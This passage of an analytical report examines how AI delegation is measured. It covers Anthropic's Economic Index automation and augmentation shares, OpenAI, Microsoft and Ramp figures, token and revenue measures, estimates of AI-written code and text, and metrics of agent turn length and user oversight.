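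| Task iteration | Works on the task jointly with Claude | Reworks a wedding speech line by line | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks how a mortgage works | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Submits a finished essay for criticism | Augmentation |

These labels describe how an exchange went, so the automation share is closer to a measure of delegated tasks than of delegated decisions. Anthropic's own example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is fully automated but requires little judgement. Anthropic therefore rates autonomy, or how much Claude had to decide, separately on a scale from 1 to 5. The two measures rank its products in opposite order. In November 2025 about three quarters of API records counted as automation, against less than half of Claude.ai conversations, yet users gave Claude more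 autonomy on Claude.ai on average.

### The readings from 2025 and 2026

For Claude.ai, the Index gives the following shares. The remaining conversations matched none of the five types.

| Conversations from | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | about 33% | 44% | 53% |

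Automation first exceeded augmentation in August 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) offers two explanations for the jump in directive conversations. Better models may produce a usable result at the first attempt, or people may have learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. According to the report, if better models are the cause, workers risk losing the tasks that models can now do, but if learning is the cause, workers who adapt may earn more.

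Three months later, more than half of the rise in directive conversations had disappeared. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and a memory of past chats, had encouraged people to work with Claude step by step. It still considered the underlying trend upward, because automation remained above its early 2025 level. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the report on February 2026, found another slight increase in augmentation. The trade publication PPC Land puts augmentation at 53%, and Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) puts automation at 44%. The directive share in the table is based on the blog Stacked Stories' recalculation of Anthropic's public data.

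It is unclear how much of this movement is real, because Anthropic kept changing the model that classifies the conversations. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for the August data. When they ran the same conversations through Sonnet 3.7, the classifier from the previous report, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. If Sonnet 3.7 left a similar share of conversations unclassified, augmentation would have been about 51%, and automation would not have overtaken it. Anthropic switched again for November, to Sonnet 4.5. It describes the effect of such changes as modest, but the four-point gap between the two classifiers in August is as large as the whole decline in automation from August to November.

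Appel and colleagues showed that directive use rose under both classifiers and across many occupations, so the increase in the first half of 2025 was probably real. Over the full period, however, automation on Claude.ai rose from 41% to 44%, which is less than the difference that changing the classifier made on the same data.

The mix of users also changes. In February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier used Claude in a directive way in 29.4% of conversations, compared with 38.1% among newer users, according to Business Data Solutions. If newer users' share of conversations grew from 30% to 50%, the overall directive share would rise from 32.0% to 33.8% even if nobody changed their habits. A similar shift may have occurred that month, because the sample week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which Anthropic says brought many first-time users. Students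 were also on winter break in many countries, and coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations.

The gap between new and experienced users is also evidence against the idea that people delegate more as they learn to trust the system. Anthropic reports that its most experienced users are more likely to go back and forth with Claude, contrary to what it supposed a year earlier. But the company can't observe people who tried Claude and left. Early customers may also have been unusual from the start, so the comparison doesn't show how any one person's habits develop.

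### Users who move to another product

A product's automation share can fall even when the company's customers delegate as much as before, because automated work can move to another of its products. For example, suppose a chat product has 100 sessions, 49 of them automated. The company then launches a separate agent, and 20 of the automated sessions move there. The chat product's automation share drops from 49% to 36% (29 of 80), but 49 of the 100 sessions across both products are still automated. If the agent then attracts 30 new automated sessions, the combined share rises to 61% (79 of 130), while the chat product's share stays at 36%.

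Programming work among Anthropic's customers appears to have shifted from Claude.ai towards the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai. Programmers increasingly use Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs code on the user's computer, and its traffic appears in the API sample.

This migration cannot account for all of the earlier decline. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about 37% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025 and 34% in November. If departures alone caused that drop, roughly 4.5 of every 100 sessions left Claude.ai. Even if all of those sessions were automated, losing them would have lowered the automation share only from 49% to 46.6%, a little over half of the recorded fall. The shift towards augmentation also appeared in many other occupations. Changes in the classifier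 and in people's habits must explain the rest, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

The API's automation share was 77% in August 2025 and about 75% in November. According to Anthropic, it then "decreased sharply" by February, although the arrival of programmers might have been expected to raise it. In the same report, Anthropic describes augmentation in the API as only slightly higher. Both can be true only if more records matched none of the five types. Claude Code may be responsible, since it splits one job into many small API calls, and a call that only reads a file has no obvious interaction type. PPC Land also attributes the fall to classification, but Anthropic does not give that explanation.

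A more basic limitation of API records is that each contains one request and one response, with nothing linking it to the exchanges before or after. A person who rejects Claude's answer and tries again produces two records, either of which may look like a task handed over and completed. Claude rated only 49% of API tasks successful in November 2025, compared with 67% on Claude.ai. A good part of what the Index counts as automation in companies' software may therefore be failed attempts that somebody later repaired or a program repeated.

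### The changed methods of June 2026

By mid-2026, long-running agents had become too important for an index to cover only chats. In its June report, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling. It grouped Claude.ai chats with Cowork, an agent for office work, and reported Claude Code separately in much of the analysis. Continuous sampling removes some distortions caused by the timing of samples. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use also rose from about 35% on weekdays to nearly half at weekends.

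The report's main text compares products and does not extend the earlier series with a new overall automation share. Anthropic used a new classifier to sort conversations by what they produced, such as an email, a recipe or an app, so that it could compare the same kind of output in different settings. On the five-point autonomy scale, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same things, and the rest because they produced different things. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one instruction from a person in Claude Code.

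More capable models explain only part of the difference. Claude Code sessions use Opus, the most powerful class of model in the comparison, far more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used the mid-range Sonnet. The product itself seems to affect how much people delegate. A user's switch from chat to an agent may therefore be the change a delegation series should record, but separate series for each product are badly suited to recording it.

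Combining the figures for the two products requires knowing how much traffic each one carries. The Index doesn't report this, because until June it took a million records from each source regardless of total volume. If delegated work had doubled in both products, every share would have stayed the same.

Following people instead of products is a partial remedy. Anthropic started a survey in April 2026 that linked the answers of about 9,700 users to as many as 20 of each person's sessions across chat, Cowork and Claude Code. Repeating this every year with the same people would show whether they delegate more, but not what they do with competitors' products. In the first round, people with a higher share of automated sessions expected AI to do more of their work within a year and were more optimistic about their pay. They reported learning from AI at about the same rate as everyone else. Anthropic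 cautions that people can lose skills without noticing, so these self-reports are weak evidence about whether they could go back to doing the work themselves.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that an occupation's automated use of AI correlates with its employment trends, while augmented use does not. This is some evidence that the split between automation and augmentation matters outside the logs, since labels that were mostly noise would be unlikely to correlate with employment. The correlation could still have another cause, for instance if companies were already cutting the jobs that are easiest to automate.

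In mid-November, the Index's dashboard still listed 26 June 2026 as its latest update. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, measures decision-making more directly than the Index does. It found that people typically made most of the choices about what to do, while Claude made most of the choices about how to do it.

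### OpenAI's and Microsoft's figures

OpenAI's ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, and the main study of it uses different categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from a sample of about 1.1 million conversations by intent, again using a model and no human readers. In 49% of messages the user was "asking" for information or advice, in 40% "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something, such as a draft or code), and in 11% "expressing" a feeling or making conversation. Doing accounted for 56% of messages about work.

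OpenAI's "doing" category resembles delegation but differs from Anthropic's "automation". If someone writes ten messages to improve one cover letter, OpenAI's scheme classifies this as "doing" and Anthropic's as "iterating". The difference between OpenAI's 40% and Anthropic's 45 to 49% in the second half of 2025 therefore does not show that Claude's users delegate more. OpenAI's sample also covers only personal accounts, leaving out company subscriptions and the API, where much of the automated work probably takes place.

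Neither scheme classifies advice well. A manager who asks a chatbot which of two suppliers to choose, and follows the answer every time, has handed over a decision, but OpenAI would count the messages as asking and Anthropic would probably count them as augmentation.

The ChatGPT study reports message volumes as well as shares, and the volumes show that a share alone can mislead. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total, but their number more than tripled, from about 213 million to 716 million a day. The share fell because personal use grew even faster.

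Microsoft's reports on AI diffusion estimate how many people use AI at all. The company takes anonymous records of activity on devices that run its software and adjusts them for other devices, internet access and population. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 16.3% of the world's population used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. The United States ranked 24th, with 28.3% of working-age people using it, compared with 64% in the United Arab Emirates.

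The adjustments matter a good deal. About seven in ten working-age Americans have a job, so the 41% of workers who reported using generative AI at work in the Real-Time Population Survey would alone make up nearly 30% of the working-age population, slightly more than Microsoft's figure for use of every kind. Either the survey over-represents enthusiasts or Microsoft misses some use, perhaps on phones. Microsoft's estimates are most useful for comparing countries, where surveys are scarce. Anthropic notes that both its own records and Microsoft's estimates show more schoolwork use in poorer countries and more leisure use in richer ones.

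### The Ramp index of business payments

Ramp provides company cards and bill-payment software to more than 40,000 American businesses. Its AI Index is the share of these businesses that paid for an AI product or service in a given month. The figures don't depend on anyone's memory and appear within weeks. In September 2025 the index was roughly 44%, compared with about 10% under the Census Bureau's original question.

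Much of the gap arises because Ramp's customers include many technology companies and young, fast-growing firms, but few of the small shops and building contractors that make up much of the Census sample. As in the Census survey, weighting by industry and size would help only in part, since a plumbing firm that uses Ramp is probably keener on technology than most plumbing firms.

The index also leaves out AI use that a firm doesn't pay for separately. Staff may use free chatbots or pay for a subscription themselves, and office software from Microsoft and Google increasingly includes AI in the basic price. If a firm cancels its ChatGPT subscription because its email provider now offers an assistant at no extra charge, Ramp records that the firm has stopped paying for AI, even though its staff may be using AI more than before. The index can also overstate use, because a forgotten subscription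 counts as adoption every month until someone cancels it.

Ramp also sees how much each firm spends, a figure without a ceiling.

### Tokens, revenue and computing power

Token counts are one of three other measures of total volume that also have no ceiling. Language models process text as tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Google said in May 2025 that it processed 480 trillion tokens a month across its products, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier, and by October 2025 it reported 1.3 quadrillion a month. That is about 160,000 tokens a month for every person alive, or more words than most novels contain, so people plainly don't read most of this text.

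Within a single period, token counts give some information about delegation. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that conversations in which Claude built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Across types of output, token use and Claude's autonomy had a correlation of 0.68. Token use tracks the value of the work less closely. Conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn roughly twice as much. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

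The amount of work a token represents changes over several years. Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and this text counts as tokens although the user may never see it. If a model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer that earlier models gave directly, output rises ninefold even though the user has delegated no more work. Agents also inflate the count by rereading documents. An agent that takes 40 steps and rereads a 50,000-token document at each one processes two million tokens of input, even if it changes only one paragraph. A later version that stored the document more efficiently could do the same job with a small fraction of the tokens.

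One advantage of revenue as a measure is that it reflects what customers were willing to pay for. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Such figures usually come from the companies themselves or from unnamed sources in the press, and outsiders can rarely verify them before a company publishes audited accounts.

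Price cuts make revenue a poor guide to how much AI is used. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. If a firm triples its use of a model while the price falls by 80%, its bill falls by 40%. Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to delegation, such as when a company adds advertising to its chatbot or millions of people pay for a subscription they use as a search engine.

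Computing power is the hardest of the three to exaggerate, since data centres need chips and electricity that other companies supply and bill for. Friar put OpenAI's capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Revenue grew almost exactly in step, at around $10 billion per gigawatt each year. But companies also use this capacity to develop new models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which only around $2 billion went on running models for customers. Tracking delegation would require yearly figures for spending on running models for customers, which no large AI company regularly publishes.

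Efficiency gains also make electricity use an unreliable measure of work done. Google reported in August 2025 that the energy needed for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year. With the same amount of electricity, Gemini could therefore answer 33 times as many such requests as a year earlier.

Among official statistics, those on investment come closest to this subject. According to figures that the Federal Reserve (2026) compiled from company filings, a group of large technology companies, including Oracle and CoreWeave, spent about $79 billion on property and equipment in the first quarter of 2025 and $156 billion a year later. The series is dependable because the filings are public and the definitions are stable, but it covers warehouses and office buildings as well as AI chips. It also reflects the demand that companies expect in coming years,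 and the spending will still be counted if demand falls short.

Measuring working time avoids some of these problems because an hour stays the same length when prices fall. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. But agents will do more work per hour as models get faster, and few firms resemble Anthropic. Another finding from the study is more relevant to human influence. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, and many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. Comparing the volume of AI output with the time people have to check it would be meaningful regardless of token prices, but it would not show whether the checking changes anything.

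## The share of code and text produced by AI

Payments, tokens and computing power measure the inputs to AI use, but software also leaves a public record of the output. Programmers add their work to a project in dated batches called commits, and GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, stores the commits of millions of public projects. Researchers can download years of this code and estimate how much of it a model wrote, without relying on a manager's memory or an AI company's cooperation. Recognising AI-written code is the hard part, because much of it is unlabelled.

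### A classifier for AI-written code

Daniotti and three co-authors (*Science*, 2026) trained a classifier to tell AI-written Python functions from human-written ones. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job, such as converting a date.

A classifier needs training examples whose origin is certain. For human-written code, the researchers used functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. They added some from 2022 and 2024 test sets so that the classifier would not mistake a newer human style for AI. They also needed AI-written functions that did the same jobs, or the classifier might have learned to recognise topics instead of authors. One language model therefore described each human function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. Using two models made traces of the human version less likely to carry over. An earlier version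 of the study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), used about 4,000 human-written functions and three OpenAI models, the newest from 2024.

On examples held back from training, the classifier had a 96% chance of ranking a random AI-written function as more AI-like than a random human-written one, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then ran it on 5 million functions from more than 30 million commits that 160,097 developers made between 2019 and 2024. About 100,000 were in the United States, and the other 60,000 came from random samples of 2,000 developers per year in each of five other countries.

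By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, compared with 23 to 24% in France and Germany and 20% in India. ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US* reports shares of 15% for Russia and 12% for China, and about 5% for the United States in 2022. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced developers used it for 27%.

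The study also tested whether developers produced more when they used more AI. It compared each person's output across quarters, after allowing for changes that affected everyone. Going from no AI to the American average of 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits. Experienced developers accounted for all of it, with a rise of 6.2%, while beginners showed no significant gain. The 2025 version put the overall rise at 2.4% and described its design as not ideal for establishing causes. Developers might, for instance, turn to AI in quarters when they are busy anyway, which would inflate the estimate. Errors in measuring each person's AI use lower it, and controlled experiments have generally found larger effects.

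Together, the two results suggest that AI was mostly replacing human typing in this period. If the number of functions grew by 3.6% and AI wrote 29% of them, people wrote about a quarter fewer functions than they would have without AI.

These numbers cover open-source Python code up to December 2024, when most AI help still came as suggestions in an editor or answers in a chat window. Claude Code and most of its rivals appeared afterwards, so the 29% figure is weak evidence of how programmers worked in late 2026.

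### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Even a good classifier misses some AI-written functions and flags some that people wrote. The share of AI-written functions that it flags is the true-positive rate, and the share of human-written functions that it flags by mistake is the false-positive rate. Together they determine what it reports:

observed share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

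Daniotti and colleagues measured both rates on their training examples and rearranged the equation:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions and 5% of human-written ones, and that AI wrote 60% of the functions. Out of every 100 functions, the classifier flags 54 correctly and 2 by mistake, or 56% in all. The formula gives (56 − 5) / (90 − 5), which is 60%. If AI had written none of the functions, the classifier would still flag 5% of them, and the formula would correctly give zero.

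Now suppose that new models write code that looks more human, and the classifier catches only 60% of it instead of 90%. AI still writes 60% of the functions, but out of every 100 functions the classifier flags 36 correctly and 2 by mistake, for a total of 38%. An analyst who keeps using the old rates calculates (38 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 39%. If the true share was 39% two years earlier, when the old rates still held, the published estimates show no change, even though AI's share rose by more than half.

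The drift also limits how high the estimate can go. At these rates, the old correction would give about 65% even if AI wrote every function. If the estimates rose to 65% and stayed there, it would look as if everyone who wanted to use AI was already using it.

Daniotti and co-authors report that their classifier still recognised code from models released after their data ended, and code from real conversations with chatbots, but with somewhat lower accuracy. Retraining it on the newer models' code improved the results. An annual series would need to retrain the classifier and recalculate the earlier years every year.

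New AI-written examples are easy to produce, but new human-written ones are hard to get because nobody can be sure that a function posted in 2026 was written without AI. The series still needs them, because programmers may pick up habits from the AI code they read, which could raise the false-positive rate. If that rate rose from 5% to 15%, the old correction would estimate that 12% of code was AI-written when none was. The closest equivalent to NOAA's reference gases for carbon dioxide would be code written each year by people paid to program under observation.

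The same error can distort comparisons between countries. If a country's true share is 12%, a false-positive rate of 8% instead of 5% on its programmers' code would raise the measured share to 15%, enough to account for the whole difference between China and Russia. The American lead over both is too large for an error of this size to explain.

### Commits that coding agents sign

Newer counts mostly rely on traces that AI agents leave. Claude Code, for example, adds a line to its commits naming Claude as co-author. Researchers can count these commits without a classifier, and the count is closer to a record of delegation because the line marks work that an agent carried out. Suggestions that a programmer accepts while typing usually leave no such mark.

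*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7.8 million commits with Claude's signature, by 185,517 people, in the first 13 months after Claude Code's release. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million software projects for traces of Claude Code and found about 1.7 million commits over almost the same period. The archive lags behind on recent commits, and they removed copies of projects, but a more than fourfold difference shows that the count depends heavily on where one searches.

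The search method affects the count even more. Many studies identify agents by their user accounts, but Khosravani and Mockus found that this would have caught only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits they detected by autumn 2025, because most were filed under the programmer's own name. OpenAI's agent Codex hardly appears in commits by any search method. It works through pull requests, which are proposals to add a set of changes to a project, and accepting a pull request often merges its commits into one and erases the agent's signature. A separate census found 814,522 pull requests from Codex, while Khosravani and Mockus found 843 commits. For Claude Code, the numbers were 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. If programmers switched from one product to the other, the amount of AI-written code could therefore appear to rise or fall sharply, depending on whether a study counted commits or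 pull requests.

Other counts use different units. Robbes and Matricon (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for any trace of an agent, following an earlier estimate in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, 2026) published a figure for AI's share of all public commits. GitHub counts pull requests that began as an agent's draft, according to Tom's Hardware (*GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, 2026). Amplifying (2026), which runs a daily index of coding agents, examined 1,990 recent public pull requests.

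| Source | What the share measures | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics* | Projects with any trace of an agent | October 2025 | 15–19% |
| Robbes and Matricon | Projects with any trace of an agent | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| O'Laughlin and colleagues | Public commits by Claude Code | February 2026 | 4% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits by any detected agent, in projects that have at least one | March 2026 | 6.7% |
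| Tom's Hardware, from GitHub | Pull requests that an agent started | March 2026 | 17% |
| Tom's Hardware, from GitHub | Pull requests that an agent started | September 2026 | over 40% |
| Amplifying | Recent public pull requests with a trace of an agent | December 2026 | 17.8% |

The share of projects is an adoption rate, so a project counts if it has even one signed commit. It also mixes old projects with new ones. *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found adoption more than twice as high in newly created projects, where agents also made a larger share of the commits. The researchers saw strong signs that they were still missing some agent use.

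The two commit shares are hard to reconcile. The 6.7% figure covers all detectable agents, but only in projects that have at least one, so the share of all public commits must be lower. SemiAnalysis put Claude Code's share alone at 4% a month earlier. It also forecast that Claude Code would make more than 20% of daily commits by the end of 2026. The pull-request figures can't be used to check that forecast because they don't count commits.

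Sampling error can't explain the gap between GitHub's 40% and Amplifying's 17.8%, because it is less than two points either way for a sample of that size. GitHub can see private projects and its own internal records, while outsiders see only the traces that remain public. If this difference in access explains the gap, public traces now miss more than half of the pull requests that agents start.

GitHub probably also misses some agent-started pull requests. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese account of GitHub's annual report, puts them at 110 million in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. With agent shares of 17% in March and 40% in September, this implies that pull requests without a detected agent also grew, from roughly 90 million to 160 million a month. GitHub gained many users in that time, but it seems unlikely that people working without agents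 nearly doubled their output in half a year.

These counts all give every commit or pull request the same weight, whatever its size. In a small sample, Khosravani and Mockus found that commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. If that ratio held generally, agents making 10% of commits would add about 17% of the lines.

Even the total number of commits is an unreliable base. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* reports 986 million commits for the whole year. Kumari (2026), in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, reports 7.38 billion for September 2026 alone, more than five times the number a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware calls the increase sixfold. Those ratios imply between 1.2 and 1.5 billion commits in September 2025, more than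 GitHub had reported for that entire year, so the two sources evidently count different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the older annual total of about one billion with a rate of 275 million a week in mid-2026, and presents the difference as a fourteenfold surge. By the newer count, GitHub was already recording around 300 million a week in September 2025, so much of that surge may come from a change in what was counted.

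### What companies count as AI-written

Company claims attract more attention than these studies. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later put the figure at 50%, and in April 2026 at 75%. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after it is added to a project, cites press reports of the 75% figure and of Microsoft's April 2025 claim that AI wrote as much as 30% of its code.

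Google has not published a definition for its headline figures. It is unclear whether they measure characters, lines or whole changes, whether accepted suggestions count the same as an agent's work, and how code that an engineer rewrites before accepting is counted. The choice of definition can double the result. In June 2024, Google researchers reported that AI had completed 50% of code characters, four months before Pichai said "more than a quarter". The researchers divided the characters that engineers accepted from suggestions by the sum of accepted and typed characters, which leaves out anything pasted or generated by other software.

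Different definitions of AI's share of code can give very different figures for the same work. In a hypothetical week, an engineer types 200 lines, accepts 100 suggested lines and merges 500 that an agent wrote. Ordinary software, of a kind used for decades, automatically generates another 1,200 lines of lists and settings files.

- AI's share of the lines that either a person or an AI wrote is 600 out of 800, or 75%.
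- AI's share of all merged lines is 600 out of 2,000, or 30%.
- The agent's share of all merged lines is 500 out of 2,000, or 25%.

Google's rise from 25% to 75% could in principle reflect a change from the last of these definitions to the first. There is no evidence of such a change, and the spread of agents makes a large real increase likely, but outsiders can't rule out that a changed definition explains part of the rise.

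Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025. The figure counts only lines merged into production, so it leaves out scripts and experiments. Anthropic calls it conservative because its system for attributing lines has gaps and because the remaining lines include automatically generated code. Its leaders have also cited 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experiments. The company doesn't disclose how large the attribution gaps are, or how it counts a line that Claude drafted and an engineer then changed.

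By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. An engineer who still wrote as much by hand as in 2024 and added seven times that amount from Claude would have an AI share of 87.5%. The 80% share could therefore be reached even if engineers had handed over hardly any of their old work, although quotes from employees who no longer write code at all suggest that many have handed over most of it. American open-source developers in 2024, by contrast, had a much lower AI share and hardly any extra output. A code share doesn't show whether AI took over work that people used to do or did work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic gives an example of the latter, a batch of more than 800 fixes that the responsible engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

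A high share of AI-written code also doesn't show who decided what the software should do. AI could write all of a company's code without anyone there losing influence. Anthropic tries to get closer to measuring who decides with a separate index of how much of its research AI leads.

### More code, but not as many releases

So far, AI has increased coding activity much more than finished software, which suggests that it is not taking over the whole job of making software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. With a 180% increase, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. He et al. (2026) found a similar imbalance between coding activity and releases.

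Part of the gap probably comes from the activity measures. An agent may save its work after every small step, where a person would save once at the end of the afternoon, which raises the number of commits without adding anything to the program. GitHub's totals are weaker evidence of the same effect. Kumari reports that commits rose more than fivefold in the year to September 2026, while accepted pull requests rose nearly fourfold.

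After code is written, someone still has to test it, check that it is safe and decide whether customers should have it. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown, and that its staff now produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Earlier limits on output, such as the number of programmers a firm could afford, matter less when these later steps take as long as they did before. Anthropic also warns that its eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

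This bottleneck may not last. According to @IT, 83% of agent-started pull requests from February 2026 were accepted within two weeks, compared with about 86% of other pull requests. By September the rate had risen to 90% for agents and had not changed for the others. Agents may have improved, or people may have begun to approve their work more readily. The acceptance rate would rise in either case. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic before it can be merged, so AI now does some of the approving too.

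Releases and downloads are useful for tracking delegation over time because AI companies can't inflate them simply by making code easier to produce. But they change slowly and unevenly, and they don't show who did the work. The ratio of coding activity to releases might be more useful than either number alone. A falling ratio could mean that AI had begun to take over testing and approval as well as writing code, but it could equally mean that agents had started saving their work less often.

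### Estimates of AI-written text

Prose has no signature to show that AI wrote it, and a single paragraph gives a classifier little evidence. The main studies therefore estimate AI's share of a whole collection of texts without judging each one. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) tracked the words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They used each word's earlier frequency to project how often it would appear in 2024, then looked for words that appeared far more often, such as "delves".

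If a group of words typical of AI writing would normally appear in 5% of abstracts but instead appears in 15%, authors probably used AI on at least 10% of them. This is a minimum because an AI-edited abstract may contain none of these words. Kobak and colleagues used this method to estimate that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. In the first version of their paper, from mid-2024, they put the minimum at 10%.

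*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of AI-modified sentences from word frequencies. It calculates which mixture of known human text and known AI text best matches the word frequencies in a given month's papers. In computer science, the estimated share in abstracts reached 22% by September 2024, up from 17.5% in February in an earlier version of the study. The share was much lower in mathematics.

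The same group applied this method outside science in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). By late 2024, AI had written or substantially changed about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, up to 24% in corporate press releases, and 14% in press releases from the United Nations. These shares had climbed steeply in 2023 and then levelled off.

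Liang and colleagues offer two explanations for the levelling off. Most people inclined to use AI for such writing may already have been doing so, or text from newer models may have become harder to distinguish from human writing. As with code, the measured share would level off in either case. Later surveys show growth in workplace use, which counts against the first explanation, although they don't cover complaints or press releases.

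People also change their writing in response to AI detection. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after researchers publicised it as a sign of AI in early 2024, while less conspicuous words that AI favours kept spreading. Authors presumably learned which words to delete. A minimum estimate of AI use based on the best-known words would have fallen that year even if everyone had kept using AI as before.

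All these text estimates use data that end in 2024, so they are as dated as the classifier study of code. They also measure delegation less directly. A customer who writes an angry page about a bank charge and asks a chatbot to make it polite delegates only the wording, while one who types "get my money back" and sends whatever comes out also delegates the argument. Both complaints would add about the same amount to the 18%.

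## How long and how freely AI agents act without people

Counts of AI-written code measure how much AI produced, but not whether anyone was watching while it worked. An AI agent's logs provide some of this information, because they record how long the agent ran before its user stepped in and whether it had to ask permission before acting. Anthropic published detailed figures of this kind in February 2026, and other companies and independent researchers have since measured some of the same things. The results agree that most stretches of agent work are short, but they don't establish how closely people supervise the long ones.

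### Turns, approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws mainly on records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn begins when Claude starts working on a user's message and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user, which counts as an interruption. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as running a command. Users can switch to full auto-approval, which lets it act without asking.

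The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between about October 2025 and early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes.

Users with fewer than 50 past sessions gave Claude full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%.

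This comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February, when the study appeared, a person had to average about five sessions a day. The most experienced users in the data are therefore very heavy users, and some may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have been paying less attention, but the higher success rate suggests that they also had less reason to intervene. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the success rate is not independent evidence.

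### The same agent in other people's logs

Two outside groups measured Claude Code turns in 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, about 69% of them with Claude Code, from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses records from companies that buy Jellyfish's software for tracking engineering teams.

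| Source | Whose Claude Code turns | Period | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive users | October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers who publish their logs | January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Corporate customers of Jellyfish | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

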